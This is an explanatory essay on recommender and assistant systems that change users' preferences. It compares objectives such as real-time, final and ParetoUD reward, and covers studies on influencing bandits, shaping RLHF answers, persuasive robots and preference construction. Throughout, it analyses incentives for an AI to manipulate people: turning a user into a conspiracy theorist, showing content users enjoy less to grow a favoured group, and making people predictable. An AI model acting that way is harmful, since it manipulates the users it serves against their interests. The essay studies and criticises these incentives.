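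Bob's natural judgement is that the system should never show him conspiracy theories, even if he has come to want them, but his altered judgement is that it should always show them. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

Adding Bob's current tastes to the description of the situation would turn this back into an ordinary decision process, but the designer would still have to decide which version of Bob's tastes to judge each step by. Using his current tastes is one option, but it has its own problems.

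### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. They find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
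| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Tastes can become locked in, or the person can end up unhappy with what they once wanted |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't aim for tastes better than these, and may still cause unwanted changes |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with the system barred from altering how tastes develop | The system may have almost nothing useful left to do |
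| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | The system is less capable and can still cause harm |
| Privileged | One state chosen by the designer | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Often only inaction qualifies |

Over three steps, real-time reward favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He loses 100, then gains 100 twice, for a total of 100, compared with 30 if the system does nothing. Over two steps, changing him yields a total of 0 and doing nothing yields 20, so the system leaves him alone. Final reward favours changing him even if there is only one step, because it judges the result by the preferences he has after becoming a conspiracy theorist.

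An assistant that maximizes initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one, and would turn him back if he recovered. It can also push people away from their original tastes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. To satisfy his initial ambition, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him at it, although he then experiences a reward of −10 at every step. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

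Planning less far ahead removes some bad incentives and creates others. A system that considers only the next step leaves the natural Bob alone, but it also has an incentive to show clickbait, which people enjoy briefly before they lose trust in the recommendations. A system with a longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account, but Carroll and colleagues prove that a longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile. In a simple class of problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change if the horizon is long enough and the change raises the person's long-run average reward.

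ParetoUD, one of two objectives Carroll and colleagues propose, is named after Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". It allows only policies that every reachable version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. Among these, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. This protects the natural Bob, but it also rules out any help that even one version of a person would oppose.

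### New music under two accounts

Whether a change in a person counts as a change in their rewards depends on how a designer measures rewards. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer about their judgements at that moment. Such techniques also pick up hunger, boredom and mistaken beliefs. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should generally not count as a change in rewards, but doubt that designers can reliably separate the two. Bandit models are one attempt to do so, by keeping value estimates separate from rewards.

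An invented example shows why the separation matters. A robot chooses music for someone on ten evenings. Familiar music is always worth 5 to them. Before the first evening, they say a new kind of music would be worth 3. Each evening they hear it, their answer moves halfway towards 7, so it goes from 3 to 5, then 6, then 6.5, and so on.

On the learning account, the new music was worth 7 all along, and the person's answers are estimates of that value, updated by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5. On the taste-change account, the answers are accurate from the start, and enjoyment itself rises. The same formula then describes the reward, as in Curmei and colleagues' model of mere exposure.

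The table compares ten evenings of new music with ten of familiar music, which is worth 50 in every case.

| Objective | New music, if the person is learning | New music, if their taste is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 70 | 30 |
| Real-time reward | 70 | 62 |
| Final reward | 70 | 70 |

If the person is learning, there is only one reward function, so the objectives agree and the robot should play the new music. If their taste is changing, the robot should play familiar music to maximise initial reward, but new music to maximise final or real-time reward, provided the arrangement lasts long enough. New music gives a higher final reward from two evenings onwards, but a higher real-time reward only from four, because over three evenings it totals 14 against 15 for familiar music. ParetoUD rules out even one evening of new music, since each is a loss of 2 by the person's original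 taste.

A designer who takes the person's first answer as their true reward will make the robot too cautious with a learner. The robot will stick to familiar music, and the learner will earn 20 fewer points over ten evenings. The opposite mistake, treating every objection as ignorance, is more worrying because the robot will keep playing music that someone actually dislikes, assuming they will discover they like it.

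Asking again after the first evening would help tell the two people apart. Both predicted 3, but the learner will report 7 and the person whose taste is changing will report 3. Real ratings are noisier, and the same person may be both learning and changing, so a designer would need to repeat the comparison. But the comparison would show whether regret is still a usable standard.

Even with a perfect measurement, we would not know what to do about the person whose taste is changing. The real-time total of 62 assumes that a 7 from their later self and a 3 from their earlier self are on the same scale, but Houlding raised the difficulty of comparing utilities between states of mind.

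### The same numbers for a trainer and a conspiracy theorist

If the new music were advertising jingles for the company that sold the robot, the numbers in the table could stay the same. Many people would still approve of a robot that taught someone to enjoy jazz and object to one that taught them to enjoy jingles.

Carroll and colleagues make this argument with a second version of Bob's problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has more energy, she is glad of the nudges and thinks the trainer should give them even when she is tired. Her rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, then no objective that depends only on the rewards and transitions can give the right answer in both cases.

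Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases but doubt designers could include everything relevant. Their model lacks, for example, a direct way for people to state preferences about being influenced. Diana might tell the trainer in advance to ignore her complaints on tired evenings, and Bob presumably would not ask for conspiracies.

Prior consent doesn't resolve every case, though. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant obeys the first request, it overrides what she wants now, and if it obeys the second, her earlier request was useless.

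### Shaping preferences and shaping answers

Some systems are meant to change what people like. Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024), in *Influencing Bandits*, study a recommender whose goal is to maximise the share of a population that favours a particular arm. There are two types of user, each with its own favourite arm, and the system knows each arriving user's type. If the user likes the recommendation, the group that favours the recommended arm grows by one; otherwise, the other group does. As the population grows, each new result changes the groups' shares less.

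The best policy may be to recommend things people enjoy less. Suppose the system wants more fans of A. Fans of A enjoy A 40% of the time and B 30% of the time, while fans of B enjoy B 30% of the time and A only 10%. Showing A to a fan of A adds another fan of A 40% of the time, but showing them B does so 70% of the time, because they usually don't enjoy B. For fans of B, showing A adds a fan of A 10% of the time and showing B does so 70% of the time. The system should therefore show everyone B.

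By Nadkarni and colleagues' formula, 70% of the population in this example would eventually favour A, compared with 54% if the system gave everyone their favourite. But users would enjoy only 30% of recommendations, instead of about 35%.

Nadkarni and colleagues also redefine regret as the growth in the favoured group that the system loses by not following its best policy. They give algorithms whose regret, defined this way, grows only logarithmically when the system has to learn how much each type enjoys each arm. A system can therefore have low regret by this measure while its users' regret, measured by what they enjoy, keeps growing.

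In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (first posted in 2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's answers without changing their rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's comparisons of outcomes. Like other ways of inferring preferences, it depends on an assumption about how people turn their rewards into answers.

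Participants learned a driving game in which each move cost a point, a coin earned one, and reaching the goal earned 50. They then compared pairs of short routes. Someone who adds up the points within each route may prefer one that collects a coin, while someone who judges the quality of the driving may prefer one that heads for the goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one way of judging or the other by three methods:

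- Displaying the relevant score for each route made people's answers fit the intended model better. Each of the three groups in this experiment had about 40 people.
- Training people to calculate the score also worked, with ten people per group. When people then moved to a different game, the training carried over for adding up points but not for judging decisions, possibly because the harder calculation had tired them.
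- Changing the question had a smaller effect, with nine people per group. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" significantly shifted answers towards adding up points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect in the same game.

In most of the experiments, systems that learned from the changed answers more often found a good way to play. In one exception, training people to add up points in the original game made learning worse.

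The experimenters had taught everyone the value of each outcome, so they had good reason to think that the rewards stayed the same. This is harder to be sure of for food or music, where asking people what they want may lead them to reconsider. Still, the approach suits the assistive bandit. A robot could ask a diner to follow win-stay-lose-shift in their requests, which would make the diner easier to help without changing what they like.

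### Robots that make people predictable

Franklin and Ashton (2022) argue in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* that social robots are especially likely to change people's preferences. They cite studies in which people followed instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet, and changed their answers to match those of a group of robots. A robot that adapts to someone's preferences also changes their behaviour, and behaviour can create new preferences. Franklin and Ashton conclude that robots designed to learn preferences are likely to alter them, and could manipulate people so that their wants become easier to predict.

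The article is a short argument with no new data, and its assumption that any change in behaviour caused by a robot produces new preferences is too strong. In the holiday experiments, however, ratings did not rise when a computer openly made the choice.

The concern about predictability applies even if the robot doesn't alter the diner's tastes. A diner who has given up on the better restaurant after one bad lunch is very easy to predict. A robot rewarded for correctly guessing the diner's next request would have a reason to keep them going to the worse restaurant and discourage them from exploring.

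*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models another way a system can serve people badly while their interests stay fixed. In the model, users decide rationally whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay, and the system tries to maximise that time. Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while working but listens longer to a favourite singer who distracts them.

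The user can steer the system by refusing the distracting music often enough. If distracting music holds them for 30 minutes on average and calm music for 10, they must accept the distracting music less than a third of the time for calm music to bring the system more listening time. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that users can align the system with their interests if they plan far enough ahead, and otherwise end up serving the system's goal. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to plan.

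This result suggests that designers should give people an easy way to object before trying to predict how their tastes will change. But the model assumes that users know what they want. Someone still learning their tastes might use the extra click to reject music they would have come to enjoy.

### Preferences that people build through interaction

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that every interactive system has some influence on preferences, so designers should limit that influence and give it an acceptable direction rather than try to build a robot that leaves preferences untouched. Citing research in psychology and economics, they say that people build their preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with others, and that even asking about a preference can help form it. They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals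 to identity and values.

They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always meets its requirements, so it would often recommend doing nothing. In its place, they propose that a system should maximise its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers, for example when work taken on to support a family leaves no time for the family.
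- Reflective endorsement requires that the person mostly approve of what happened when they look back.
- Bounded influence limits how far the system moves preferences from where a comparison policy would have left them.
- Epistemic integrity requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty tells a system that is unsure what the person wants to keep their options open.

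Epistemic integrity applies most directly to someone learning about fixed tastes, because their estimate of how much they like an option is a belief about a fact. The reward schedules that steered people towards one of two equally generous options would probably violate it. Epistemic integrity applies less to changing tastes, because someone can acquire a taste for jingles without believing anything false.

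Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Kanwal and Tran rely on bounded influence to rule out such cases, but their definition penalises good changes too. It caps the total distance from the comparison policy, summed over every step. In the music example, if the person would otherwise have kept listening to familiar music, their taste settles about 4 points away from where it would have been. Every further evening then adds about 4 to the total. Any lasting change will eventually exceed a fixed limit, even if the person welcomes the change and the robot stopped encouraging it long ago.

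Another limit is meant to control the speed of change, but its formula again measures distance from the comparison policy. A taste that jumps 2 points in one evening and one that rises by 0.1 points per evening for 20 evenings both end up 2 points away. A limit on the change from one evening to the next would capture speed better.

Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch and do not specify how to measure the layers, how much influence to allow, or which comparison policy to use. They suggest a human tutor might be a suitable comparison for an educational system. They acknowledge that comparing against no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because leaving the person alone may do more harm than influencing them. The choices they leave open decide what the system may do, so the framework mostly identifies where designers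 have to make moral judgements.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target because they change and depend on context, so no single set can guide a general assistant. It proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

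This would explain why the same influence can be acceptable from one robot and not from another. A music tutor may play unfamiliar jazz to a reluctant pupil, because pupils expect a tutor to broaden their tastes. A record company's robot that does the same to sell its catalogue lacks that justification. Standards for a role can also account for facts that the rewards don't capture, such as whether the person asked for the influence, knows about it and can stop it. But people would still have to agree on how much influence each role permits, which will be hardest for new roles such as an AI companion.

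An obvious rule for a household robot is to offer one evening of the new music, explain why, and let the person decide whether to continue. The learner in the example would find out that evening that the music is better than they thought. A person whose taste is changing would give up 2 points that evening, and their liking for the new music would rise from 3 to 5, level with the familiar music. They would then be deciding whether to continue with somewhat different tastes from those they had when they agreed to try it.
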